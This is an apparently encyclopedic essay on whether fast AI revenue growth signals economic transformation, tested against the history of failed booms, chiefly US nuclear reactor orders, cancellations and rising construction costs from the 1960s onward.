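# Technologies with rapid early revenue that never became transformative

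## Revenue booms, transformative technologies and survivorship bias

A revenue boom is a period of a few years in which sales, firm orders or investment in a new technology grow far faster than the economy around it. Railways, electricity and the internet all had such booms and went on to change how whole economies work. Other booms faded or settled into ordinary industries. American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, which were programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. In the 2010s, they bought software built on Hadoop, a free system for storing and processing very large data sets across many computers. Cryptocurrency exchanges, 3D televisions and virtual-reality headsets also grew fast for some years. None of these technologies has yet been transformative, meaning that none has measurably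 changed output or productivity across the economy. Several remain useful, and some are still growing.

### The inference from AI revenue

The failed booms are relevant to an argument that has become common in 2026. People argue that because AI revenue is growing at record speed, customers must find AI enormously useful, and that economy-wide transformation is therefore probably near.

You and Bye (2026) give a careful version of this argument in *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers of frontier AI models, had passed $100 billion by August 2026. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely even double their sales in a year. They calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling annually, it would reach the size of today's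 world economy in about six years. (Six triplings would turn $105 billion into roughly $77 trillion, the same order of magnitude as annual world output.) They call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They conclude that either growth will slow within about six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how likely the slowdown is. Extending the line on the chart does not help, because no industry could collect revenue on the scale of world output unless the economy had already been transformed. Anyone who assumes that the line continues is therefore assuming the transformation too. A contributor to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that a revenue chart settles nothing, because whether growth continues depends on causes outside the chart.

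This objection goes a little too far. Past growth is evidence that a great many customers have found the product worth paying for, and each further year of tripling would make a slowdown look less certain. To judge how strong that evidence is, we need to know what usually happened after earlier technologies sold unusually fast.

### Orders, revenue, run rate and investment

Accounts of technology booms mix several quantities that can move years apart.

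- An **order** is a customer's commitment to buy. A utility that signs a contract for a reactor due in ten years has placed an order, and it may still cancel.
- **Recognised revenue** is the amount a seller's accounts credit to a period for goods or services delivered in it. A software firm that receives $3 million up front for a three-year subscription recognises $1 million a year.
- **Run rate** is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A firm that takes in $10 million in March has a run rate of $120 million, whatever happens in April.
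- **Investment** is spending on capacity or development ahead of sales. A company that puts up a $1 billion data centre has invested $1 billion, whether or not anyone rents it.

The same dollar can be counted under two of these headings. When a company buys chips for its data centre, its investment is the chip maker's revenue, so a supplier can have a few years of high revenue based only on its customers' hopes. Reported revenue also depends on accounting rules. According to You and Bye, when customers reach a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the share that the platform passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80.

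A deeper problem is that all four figures measure what buyers pay or promise to pay, not what they gain. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* describes a 2014 study of electronic medical records. Even six years after adopting the systems, hospitals in areas with few health-technology workers had substantially higher costs and little benefit, although the companies that sold the systems had collected their revenue.

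### General-purpose technologies, light bulbs and microscopes

Economists call the kind of technology that changes an economy a general-purpose technology. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it as one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

The last criterion is the most important. Agrawal and colleagues explain that an innovation in the producing industry makes research and development more productive in the industries downstream. Their new products and processes then lead to more innovation in the producing industry, and the cycle repeats. Electric motors are the standard example. A factory that replaced its belts and shafts with motors saved energy and could also move its machines. Firms went on to redesign their factories around the flow of work, and that redesign was itself an invention.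 Agrawal and colleagues call this effort "co-invention", and its cost is a major reason why productivity gains from new technologies arrive late or, for some adopters, never.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) take up the same idea in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. They distinguish three types of inventions by how their effect on productivity changes over time, and give each type an emblem.

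The light bulb raises the level of productivity once. Suppose good lighting raises output per hour by 2% and spreads evenly to every workplace over twenty years. Productivity growth is then about 0.1 percentage points higher in each of those years. Once every workplace has lighting, growth returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 2% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The dynamo, which generates electric current, represents general-purpose technologies. Each invention that builds on such a technology adds its own light-bulb effect, and these effects overlap. The core technology also gets better and cheaper, which keeps raising the level of productivity that the economy is heading towards. As a result, faster growth can last for decades.

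The microscope represents inventions that provide new methods of invention. These make research cheaper or more effective, and so speed up other improvements. For example, corn hybridisation gave breeders a procedure for creating new varieties, rather than a single good variety, which would have been comparable to the light bulb.

These types overlap. Baily and colleagues concede that demand for light bulbs helped to bring about central power stations, and they list printing both as a general-purpose technology and as an invention of a method of invention. They judge that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. Writing in September 2025, they found the evidence strongest on continual improvement and weakest on widespread adoption, and they thought the ultimate test would be whether the businesses buying generative AI could use it profitably at scale.

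It is hard to tell from early revenue whether a technology will be transformative. A light bulb and a dynamo can have much the same sales curve in their early years, climbing steeply as customers adopt them. They differ in what customers go on to invent, which the seller's accounts do not record.

### The higher bar for "transformative AI"

"Transformative AI" usually means something much larger than a general-purpose technology. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) traces the phrase to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 had in mind a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also notes that some observers set the threshold at annual real output growth of at least 30%, about ten times the industrial-era average and enough to double the economy in a little over two and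 a half years. By 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the three economists had settled on a milder definition, productivity growth at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is 2% a year, the threshold is 6% to 10%.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, illustrates the gap between the two standards for "transformative". It models three paths for the US economy without assigning them probabilities. By 2030, AI leaves GDP 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been on the modest path, 8.3% higher on the substantial path and 32% higher on the extreme path. An 8.3% gain within a few years would easily count as transformative in the ordinary sense of a measurable, economy-wide change, but Korinek and colleagues apply the word only to the extreme path, on which GDP growth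 reaches 15% a year.

The chance that a revenue boom leads to a general-purpose technology therefore can't be used as the chance that it leads to growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all revenue booms led to a general-purpose technology, and that one in twenty of those technologies brought growth on that scale. A new boom would then have a 50% chance of leading to a general-purpose technology and a 2.5% chance of leading to one that brought such growth.

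There is almost no historical evidence for estimating that second fraction. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from "revolutionary" ones and finds only two close analogues for the change AI would bring if it replaced human labour in most domains: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two cases are too few to estimate a frequency, and the first has no revenue data. A case for transformative AI in the strong sense therefore has to rest mainly on what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Comparisons with past booms can help assess the weaker claim.

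### Why a list of successes cannot test the inference

Most historical comparisons for AI come from a short list. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, compares AI to steam, electricity and computing. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) opens with the widespread belief that AI will rank with the railway, electric power, the car, the personal computer and the internet. Baily and colleagues' table of general-purpose technologies lists sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet, all included because they changed the economy. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that economic models give little help in foreseeing the next important technology, and that economists' tools become useful once someone has identified it.

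Such lists are suitable for some purposes. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) uses steam, electricity and computing to examine how long big productivity effects take to arrive, and successes are the right cases for that question. But successes alone can't show whether a boom will lead to transformation at all.

Suppose that 100 restaurants open in a city in one year, and that 20 of them have queues in their first month. Five years later, 6 of those 20 are still open, along with 4 of the other 80. A newcomer wants to know whether an opening queue means that a restaurant will last. She looks up the history of every restaurant in the current guide and finds six that began with queues. All six survived, so the odds look like 100%. They are actually 6 in 20, or 30%, because the guide leaves out the 14 restaurants that opened with queues and later closed.

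The 20 restaurants with queues are the reference class, the set of past cases to compare a new one with. The 30% is the base rate, the share of that class with a given outcome. The newcomer showed survivorship bias when she judged the odds from a list that records successes more often than failures. A partial record of the failures reduces the error without removing it. If local people remember all six survivors but only two of the fourteen restaurants that closed, they will put the chance of survival at 6 in 8, or 75%. Anyone who knew what share of the failures had been forgotten could correct that estimate.

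Sceptics would be wrong to dismiss the queues, however. Restaurants with queues survived six times as often as quiet ones (30% against 5%), so a queue was good evidence that a restaurant would last, even though most restaurants with queues closed. Record revenue could likewise be good evidence that AI will transform the economy without making that outcome more likely than not.

It is hard to choose a reference class for frontier AI. You and Bye find that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. A class limited to booms of that speed and scale would contain almost no cases, while one wide enough to be useful would group frontier AI with technologies like 3D television. The wide class can provide a starting estimate, which should then be adjusted, perhaps by a lot, using evidence specific to AI.

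### How a boom ends without transformation

A boom can stop short of transformation in three main ways. The first is collapse, in which demand falls and the product mostly disappears, as when a toy sells out one Christmas and is in discount bins by the next. The second is a lasting but limited industry. Microwave ovens still sell in large numbers every year, but nobody credits them with a new era of economic growth. The third is absorption, in which the product category shrinks while other products take over its function. Drivers still navigate by satellite, but most now use a phone instead of a separate device on the dashboard. EconoFact gives the older example of early nineteenth-century canals, which railways made redundant. Absorption is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because the sellers can fail while the idea succeeds.

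A financial crash does not by itself put a technology in any of these groups. Railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines across the United States, many went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed. Share prices of internet companies collapsed after the late 1990s. Both technologies still transformed the economy, so a fall in investment or share prices shows only that investors had expected too much too soon.

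It can take decades to tell whether a technology is transformative. Crafts finds a substantial lag before steam and electricity had big effects on productivity. Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, and Baily and colleagues date electricity's initial impact to the early twentieth century. In 1890, the productivity figures would have supported an observer who dismissed electricity as a passing boom in lighting. The judgement that a technology never became transformative is therefore provisional for virtual-reality headsets, which may still need more time. It is much firmer for American nuclear power, where the boom in orders began more than sixty years ago.

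## US nuclear reactor orders, 1963 to 1978, and their cancellation

Between the mid-1950s and 1978, American electric utilities placed firm orders for about 250 nuclear reactors. They later canceled nearly half of them, and no utility ordered another for thirty years. A reactor took five to nine years to license and build, so new plants kept opening through the 1980s.

### Orders and cancellations by year

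Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, counted orders for the steam supply system, meaning the reactor and the equipment that uses its heat to make steam. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, uses the same definition because a utility that cancels a signed contract for this equipment owes at least a cancellation fee.

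| Year | Orders (Montgomery and Quirk) | Cancellations (Montgomery and Quirk) | Orders (Energy Information Administration) | Cancellations (Energy Information Administration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| 1964 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | – | – |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 | – | – |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 | – | – |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | – | – |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | – | – |
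| 1971 | 21 | 1 | – | – |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | – | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | – | – | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | – | – | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | – | – | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | – | – | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | – | – | 0 | 18 |

Orders came in two waves. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965 and a total of 52 in 1966 and 1967. Orders fell to eight in 1969, then rose to a peak of about 40 a year in 1972 and 1973, before dropping to four in 1975. Over 1975 and 1976, cancellations exceeded new orders by seven or nine, depending on the count. Gielecki and Hewlett point out in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that no reactor ordered after 1973 was built. Energy Information Administration figures put the number of those orders at 41.

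Published totals differ, mostly because they cover different periods. Montgomery and Quirk's annual figures add up to 253 orders from 1955 to 1976. Of these, 220 were placed from 1966 to 1974, and 15 were placed before 1963, mainly for small prototypes. The Energy Information Administration counts 251 orders up to 1978. Power Magazine (2018) gives a total of about 230, but it counts projects that federal regulators examined.

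Sources differ on the number of cancellations. The Energy Information Administration lists 100 by the end of 1982. *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, a list from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, covers the same generation of plants through 1995 but includes only 93. Its count is lower because the NRC counts a cancellation only if the utility had filed for a licence, and utilities had not filed for 29 of the 100. Utilities abandoned another 20 commercial reactors after 1982, which brings the total to about 120. A little over half of the orders therefore led to a working plant.

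The two annual series also date some cancellations differently. Pacific Gas and Electric gave up a site at Mendocino, California, in 1973 but kept its two reactor orders for use elsewhere until 1979. Montgomery and Quirk record the cancellations in 1973, and the Energy Information Administration records them in 1979.

### The turnkey contracts

In 1962 the American reactor business had almost no customers. Utilities would not risk financing large reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, showed no wish to subsidise them. Congress set aside $20 million to help with two commercial-size plants. Westinghouse built both under "turnkey" contracts, in which the manufacturer designs the plant, builds it, takes it through licensing and hands it over in working order for a fixed price. The buyer pays the interest during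 construction, but the manufacturer pays for any cost overrun.

Even with the subsidy, these two plants cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, while a coal plant cost $110 to $160. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. Reactor fuel was cheaper than coal, so at that price nuclear power was the cheaper choice for the site. Montgomery and Quirk describe it as the first American reactor to go ahead purely on economic grounds. For the next two and a half years, General Electric, Westinghouse and some smaller rivals offered similar prices. In all, thirteen plants were built on turnkey terms.

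General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on them. Montgomery and Quirk set the prices that utilities reported beside the AEC's later estimates of what the plants had cost to build:

| Manufacturer | Plants | Price to utilities | Estimated cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7 | $773 million | $1,381 million | $608 million |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478 million | $949 million | $471 million |
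| Total | 13 | $1,251 million | $2,330 million | $1,079 million |

If these figures are right, customers paid about 54 cents for each dollar of cost. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates educated guesses at best, though correspondence with executives at the two companies also suggested a combined loss of around $1 billion.

Utilities saw the turnkey prices but not the losses behind them. General Electric withdrew its turnkey offer in June 1966, before most of that year's 23 new plants were announced, so most of the buyers bore the risk of overruns themselves. They also had little experience to go on. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, note that by 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest in operation produced 255. Optimism was still widespread. In November 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg said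 that the reactors ordered that year would make electricity for 25% less than coal. General Electric's own annual report contained at least one public warning, acknowledging that earlier commitments made to win customers were still affecting earnings. The president of the National Coal Association drew attention to it, but he represented a competing industry. When the plants ordered without a fixed price finally opened, they cost two to three times as much as the turnkey prices had suggested.

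It is unclear whether the manufacturers knowingly sold at a loss to create a market. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the contracts as, in effect, loss leaders, but Montgomery and Quirk are less sure. In one version of the story, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even if it could build two more plants like it, since each would be cheaper than the last. Yet much of the overrun came from changes after 1966, which the manufacturers could foresee no better than the utilities could. Westinghouse said that its labour costs, which had been growing by about 5% a year, grew by 30% a year from 1967.

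Montgomery and Quirk suggest instead that the manufacturers were paying for a demonstration. Once utilities were convinced that large reactors would work, the manufacturers handed the risk of cost overruns back to them. The utilities were regulated monopolies and could pass higher costs on in electricity bills. They also had reasons to buy reactors that were slightly more expensive than coal plants. Reactors protected them against a rise in fossil fuel prices, and because regulators allowed them a return on invested capital, a plant that was expensive to build and cheap to run raised their permitted profits.

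This clears the manufacturers of deceit, or at least means that deceit isn't needed to explain what happened. But the turnkey sales still aren't evidence that nuclear power was competitive, because the thirteen customers signed contracts at prices that left out almost half the cost.

### How demand forecasts produced the orders

Utilities chose nuclear plants over coal because reactors looked cheap. They ordered so many plants of any kind because of the demand they forecast. Utilities had a legal duty to provide reliable service and had to order a plant most of a decade before it could run, so they based their orders on expected demand.

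From 1966 to 1972, the industry's regional councils forecast that peak demand, the highest load in a year, would grow by around 7% a year or more. At 7%, demand doubles in about ten years. The forecast for the Southeast from 1972 to 1977 was 10.8% a year, which would double demand in under seven years.

Clean-air rules and rising coal prices pushed utilities towards nuclear power again in the early 1970s, which helps explain the second wave of orders. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 raised fuel costs. Electricity prices went up, the economy slowed, and demand grew much less than utilities had planned for. Forecasts came down only gradually. Those made in 1974 still put growth in peak demand at 5.5% to 8.7% a year, depending on the region. By 1981 the range was 1.8% to 4.2%. The forecast for the Southeast was 2.8%, at which demand would take 25 years to double.

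An example shows why this was so destructive. Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts and owns 12,000 megawatts of plants, which gives it a 20% reserve. If demand grows 7% a year, as the utility expects, the peak will reach about 19,700 megawatts in ten years, and the utility will need about 23,600 megawatts of capacity to keep the same reserve. It orders twelve 1,000-megawatt reactors to cover the difference.

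If demand grows by 3% a year instead, peak demand will be about 13,400 megawatts after ten years, and the utility will need about 16,100 megawatts of capacity. Five of the twelve reactors will be enough to reach that capacity. The utility won't need the other seven on the original schedule, and it won't need the twelfth until year 22. Demand will still have grown by a third, but the need for new plants will have dropped by more than half, because utilities order new plants to meet growth in demand.

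The utility could finish the seven reactors late instead of cancelling them. But a half-built plant needs maintenance, and a longer wait makes it less certain that the finished reactor will be cheaper than the alternatives. The Energy Information Administration concluded that it was usually better to postpone a reactor if the delay would be short and to cancel it if the delay would be long.

### Forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000

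Government forecasters made similar assumptions. In 1972 the AEC estimated that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or roughly the capacity of one large reactor). Gielecki and Hewlett compare this with the actual capacity in May 1994, which was 99 gigawatts. Almost no new plants were still to come by then, and even the low end of the AEC's range was more than eight times the actual figure.

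These forecasts far exceeded existing capacity and orders because the AEC assumed that the boom would continue and grow. Reactors in operation and on order peaked at about 217 gigawatts at the end of 1974, roughly a quarter of the AEC's lower figure.

Later forecasts were lower but still much too high. In November 1974, a year after the oil embargo, the federal government's "Project Independence" report called for nuclear power to provide more than half of the country's generating capacity by the twenty-first century. In 1979 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, published a scenario of 340 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, based on existing orders and the government's expectations before the Three Mile Island accident that March. Utilities had cancelled more than 50 reactors by then.

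### Why utilities cancelled

The last American reactor orders were in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania that people often blame for the end of American reactor building. Of the 100 cancellations up to the end of 1982, 52 had happened by the end of 1978. Holl and colleagues describe a de facto national moratorium on buying nuclear equipment as early as 1977. The oil shock fits the dates much better, since orders collapsed within about a year of it and 93 of the 100 cancellations came after it.

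The Three Mile Island accident may still have made matters worse. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, and cancellations rose from an average of nine a year in 1974–78 to twelve a year in 1979–82. The accident probably also made a recovery less likely. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider".

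The Energy Information Administration's study gathered the reasons for each of the 100 cancellations from regulators' decisions and from the utilities themselves. Most cancellations had more than one:

| Reason | Cancellations in which it played a part |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast growth in demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | about 38 |
| Alternatives had become cheaper | 18 |
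| A state refused permission | 6 |

GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covered power plants of every type, also listed slower demand growth first and finance second. But utilities have good reason to blame expensive mistakes on things outside their control, and a tally of reasons gives minor ones the same weight as decisive ones. A better test is whether an explanation can account for the pattern of cancellations.

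The strongest evidence that falling demand forecasts led to cancellations comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the federal government. TVA could raise money easily, so a shortage of capital can't explain its cancellations. Its forecasts fell so far that it cancelled four reactors in 1982 and four more in 1984, including one that had been 44% complete in mid-1982 and had already cost at least $900 million.

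Demand cannot fully explain the cancellations, though. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity but only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about 23 gigawatts of capacity. These figures don't account for how much fossil capacity was on order, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something about reactors made utilities more likely to cancel them. In regions that still burned a lot of oil and gas, a new nuclear plant could have paid for itself by replacing that fuel, even if demand didn't grow. The Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled plants would have brought a net economic benefit if utilities had finished them.

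Finance helps explain why utilities gave up reactors they had ordered. In 1965 private utilities raised 30% of their capital from outside investors, and by 1980 the share was 53%. Their stock was mostly trading below book value, the value of the company's assets in its accounts, so issuing more of it hurt existing shareholders. Reactors cost more than coal plants, took longer to build, and had an uncertain final cost. A utility that was short of money and had just lowered its demand forecast could cancel a reactor to improve its cash flow and still meet its duty to supply electricity.

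Regulation added delay and cost, which could make a coal plant the better choice or exhaust a utility's ability to borrow, but the Energy Information Administration did not consider it a sufficient reason for cancellation on its own. Public opposition had its clearest effect on particular sites. Most of the cancellations of 1972, before the oil shock, involved local objections or unsuitable land. Residents near Cayuga Lake in New York, for example, feared that a plant would warm the water, and the AEC found the ground at Malibu in California geologically unsound. Opposition also led to a 1976 California law that blocked new sites until the country had solved the problem of nuclear waste. The law contributed to at least four cancellations. But Californians voted two to one that year against a proposal to halt nuclear construction.

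Slower growth in electricity demand therefore best explains why orders stopped so suddenly. The cost and financing of reactors best explain why nuclear plants fared worse than other power plants. If demand had kept growing at 7% a year, utilities would probably have finished many of these plants despite the regulators and protesters, and passed the cost on to their customers.

### The case against calling it a failure

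About 130 of the reactors ordered began operating, and they have been useful. The number in operation rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991. In most years before 1988 the average plant produced less than 60% of its maximum possible annual output, but by the early 1990s it produced more than 70%. Reactors generated 21% of American electricity in 1993 and almost 19% in 2024. Worldwide, nuclear power supplies about 9% of electricity.

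France went much further with nuclear power than the United States. Lanouette wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* around 1985 that reactors already supplied about half of the electricity in France and Belgium. The French share has since risen to around two-thirds. This is good evidence that the American collapse was not inevitable and that reactors can supply most of a large country's electricity.

France's reactor programme does not show that nuclear power was transformative. Early supporters had hoped for an energy revolution in which fuel would add almost nothing to the price of electricity. Fuel did become a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but the plants cost so much to build that electricity did not become dramatically cheaper. A factory that switches from coal power to nuclear power receives the same electricity, so it has no new reason to redesign its machines or products. French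 productivity growth slowed after 1973, as it did in neighbouring countries, even while France was building its reactors. In the United States, nuclear power did not expand as much as the orders and forecasts had indicated, and the plants that did open produced no measurable change in the wider economy.

### The revival of 2025–26

Interest in new reactors has returned before. In 1974 Georgia Power cancelled two reactors called Vogtle 3 and 4. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* describes citizen opposition at the time and regulatory changes that raised costs. The company later built two new reactors under the same names, which opened in 2023 and 2024. Most other projects of that generation did less well. The NRC's list includes 16 planned reactors that developers cancelled between 2010 and 2019, including two in South Carolina that were already under construction.

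The present revival has more political support. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that President Trump signed executive orders in May 2025 aimed at quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Capacity is still just under 100 gigawatts, so meeting that goal would mean adding about 300 in 24 years, or more than 12 a year. The United States added about 4 gigawatts a year between the end of 1973 and 1994, when the plants ordered during the boom were opening.

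Once again, the case for building reactors rests on a forecast of demand. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *A Strategy for Financing the Nuclear Future*, which argues for gas and nuclear power over wind and solar, expects American electricity demand to grow by more than 50% by 2050, largely because of data centres, after nearly two decades of little or no growth. Growth of 50% over 25 years is only about 1.6% a year, which is lower than any of the regional forecasts utilities were using when they cancelled 18 reactors in 1982. That rate can support new plants, especially where old ones are closing, but it is far below the growth that led utilities to order so many reactors in 1973.

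A utility in 1973 had only a forecast that its customers would want more electricity, whereas some of the new customers are signing contracts. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, so that its owner could restart it. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which had closed in 2020. These buyers' need for power still depends on the AI boom. Both agreements are also for restarts of plants that earlier customers have largely paid for, so they give little indication of whether anyone can build a new reactor at a price that buyers will accept.

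## Why nuclear construction costs rose

General Electric may have priced its first turnkey reactor in the hope that each later plant would be cheaper to build. In most countries, later plants cost more, which made reactors harder to finance and easier to cancel. The lesson for other booms depends on how widespread the increase was. If reactors get more expensive wherever people build them, nuclear power was always a poor candidate to transform an economy, but if the rise was mostly American, the boom might have gone better under different management.

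### The experience curve

In many industries, unit costs fall as producers gain experience. The usual description is the experience curve:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each time the number of units doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20%. If b is below zero, costs rise with experience and the learning rate is negative.

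Small differences add up over six doublings:

| Units built | Cost at a 20% learning rate | Cost at a −10% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 110 |
| 4 | 64 | 121 |
| 8 | 51 | 133 |
| 16 | 41 | 146 |
| 32 | 33 | 161 |
| 64 | 26 | 177 |

If the first unit costs $1 billion, the 64th costs about $260 million in one case and $1.77 billion in the other.

Forecasters usually assume that nuclear power has a positive learning rate, meaning that costs fall as total capacity grows. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found assumed rates of 1% to 10% in published guidelines and energy models. When they fitted a curve to the costs of 107 American plants, they got −115%. At that rate, cost multiplies by 2.15 with each doubling of capacity, or by about ten over three doublings. Six doublings would multiply it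 by almost 100, far more than any of the historical studies report. The figure is therefore best read as a summary of a steep rise and is unsuitable for extrapolation.

A learning rate is also only a correlation. Cumulative output never falls, so if something else rises over the same years, such as wages or the number of safety rules, its effect on cost will look like an effect of experience.

### Overnight cost and interest

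Most studies of reactor costs use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it overnight and paid no interest. Real plants take years to build, and the owner pays interest on money borrowed at the start before the plant earns any revenue.

If a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion and the owner borrows at 8%, spending the money evenly over five years adds about $1.1 billion in interest. Spreading the same spending over ten years adds about $2.5 billion, so the delay makes the plant about $1.4 billion more expensive without any change to its materials or labour.

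Delay usually raises the overnight cost too, because the owner has to keep paying engineers and supervisors and renting cranes. Interest alone can be a large part of the bill. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, cites an average of 46% of the upfront cost for American reactors, and a range of 12% to 54% under reasonable assumptions about interest rates and construction times.

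### American and French costs

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) covers 99 American reactors. The busbar cost is the cost of each unit of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, operation and fuel. Koomey and Hultman calculated it for each reactor and compared the historical medians with then-recent projections for new plants. Several projections of construction cost, building time and operating cost were far below the medians, and Koomey and Hultman argued that anyone making such a projection should have to justify it.

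Costs at individual plants varied widely around the averages. *Weighing the financial risks of nuclear power*, a 2007 press release about a companion study, gives a range from 3 cents to nearly 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Daniel Kammen, one of the researchers, said that some of the best plants were older ones with simple designs. Part of the range reflects how well each plant ran, because a reactor that is often shut down spreads its construction cost over less electricity. But construction costs varied too. The most expensive reactor in Koomey and Hultman's data opened in 1989 and cost $13,807 per kilowatt including interest, in 1994 dollars.

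France should have done much better at controlling costs, because one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of the same basic type from the 1970s to the 1990s and ordered them in large batches. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of this time, later recalled that when an engineer had a good idea for an improvement, the company saved it for the next series of reactors and left the current one unchanged.

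Even so, costs rose. Arnulf Grubler estimated by how much in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) and an earlier working paper, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009). The government had published EDF's total construction spending for each year, but not the cost of each reactor. Grubler used construction start and finish dates to estimate how much capacity was built each year, then divided that year's spending by it. For example, if EDF spent 10 billion francs in a year and completed a fifth of the work on each of ten 1,000-megawatt reactors, it built the equivalent of 2,000 megawatts at 5,000 francs per kilowatt.

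By this method, the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the early ones. Grubler ran 24 versions of the calculation with different assumptions about the timing of spending, and the increase stayed between threefold and a little over fourfold. Average construction time also doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 months for the last. Operating costs were roughly flat from 1984.

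In 2012, France's national audit court published better data on construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used the data to show that earlier studies had overestimated the French increase. They agreed that French reactors became more expensive, but found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. So EDF's builders did learn, but they lost much of the benefit when the company moved to a larger or more complex model.

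### The dispute over the international record

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus questioned whether the United States and France were typical. They compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors in those two countries, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, which together had built 58% of the world's reactors. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, describes much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and a continuous decline in South Korea. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, a research group that supports nuclear power.

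Gilbert and colleagues disagreed, as did Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Much of the disagreement is about which years and reactors to count. Lovering and colleagues included the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, some of only tens of megawatts, and the turnkey plants that followed. Costs per kilowatt fell over that period, so including it makes the American record look better. Koomey and colleagues object that we can learn little about the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant from such small reactors.

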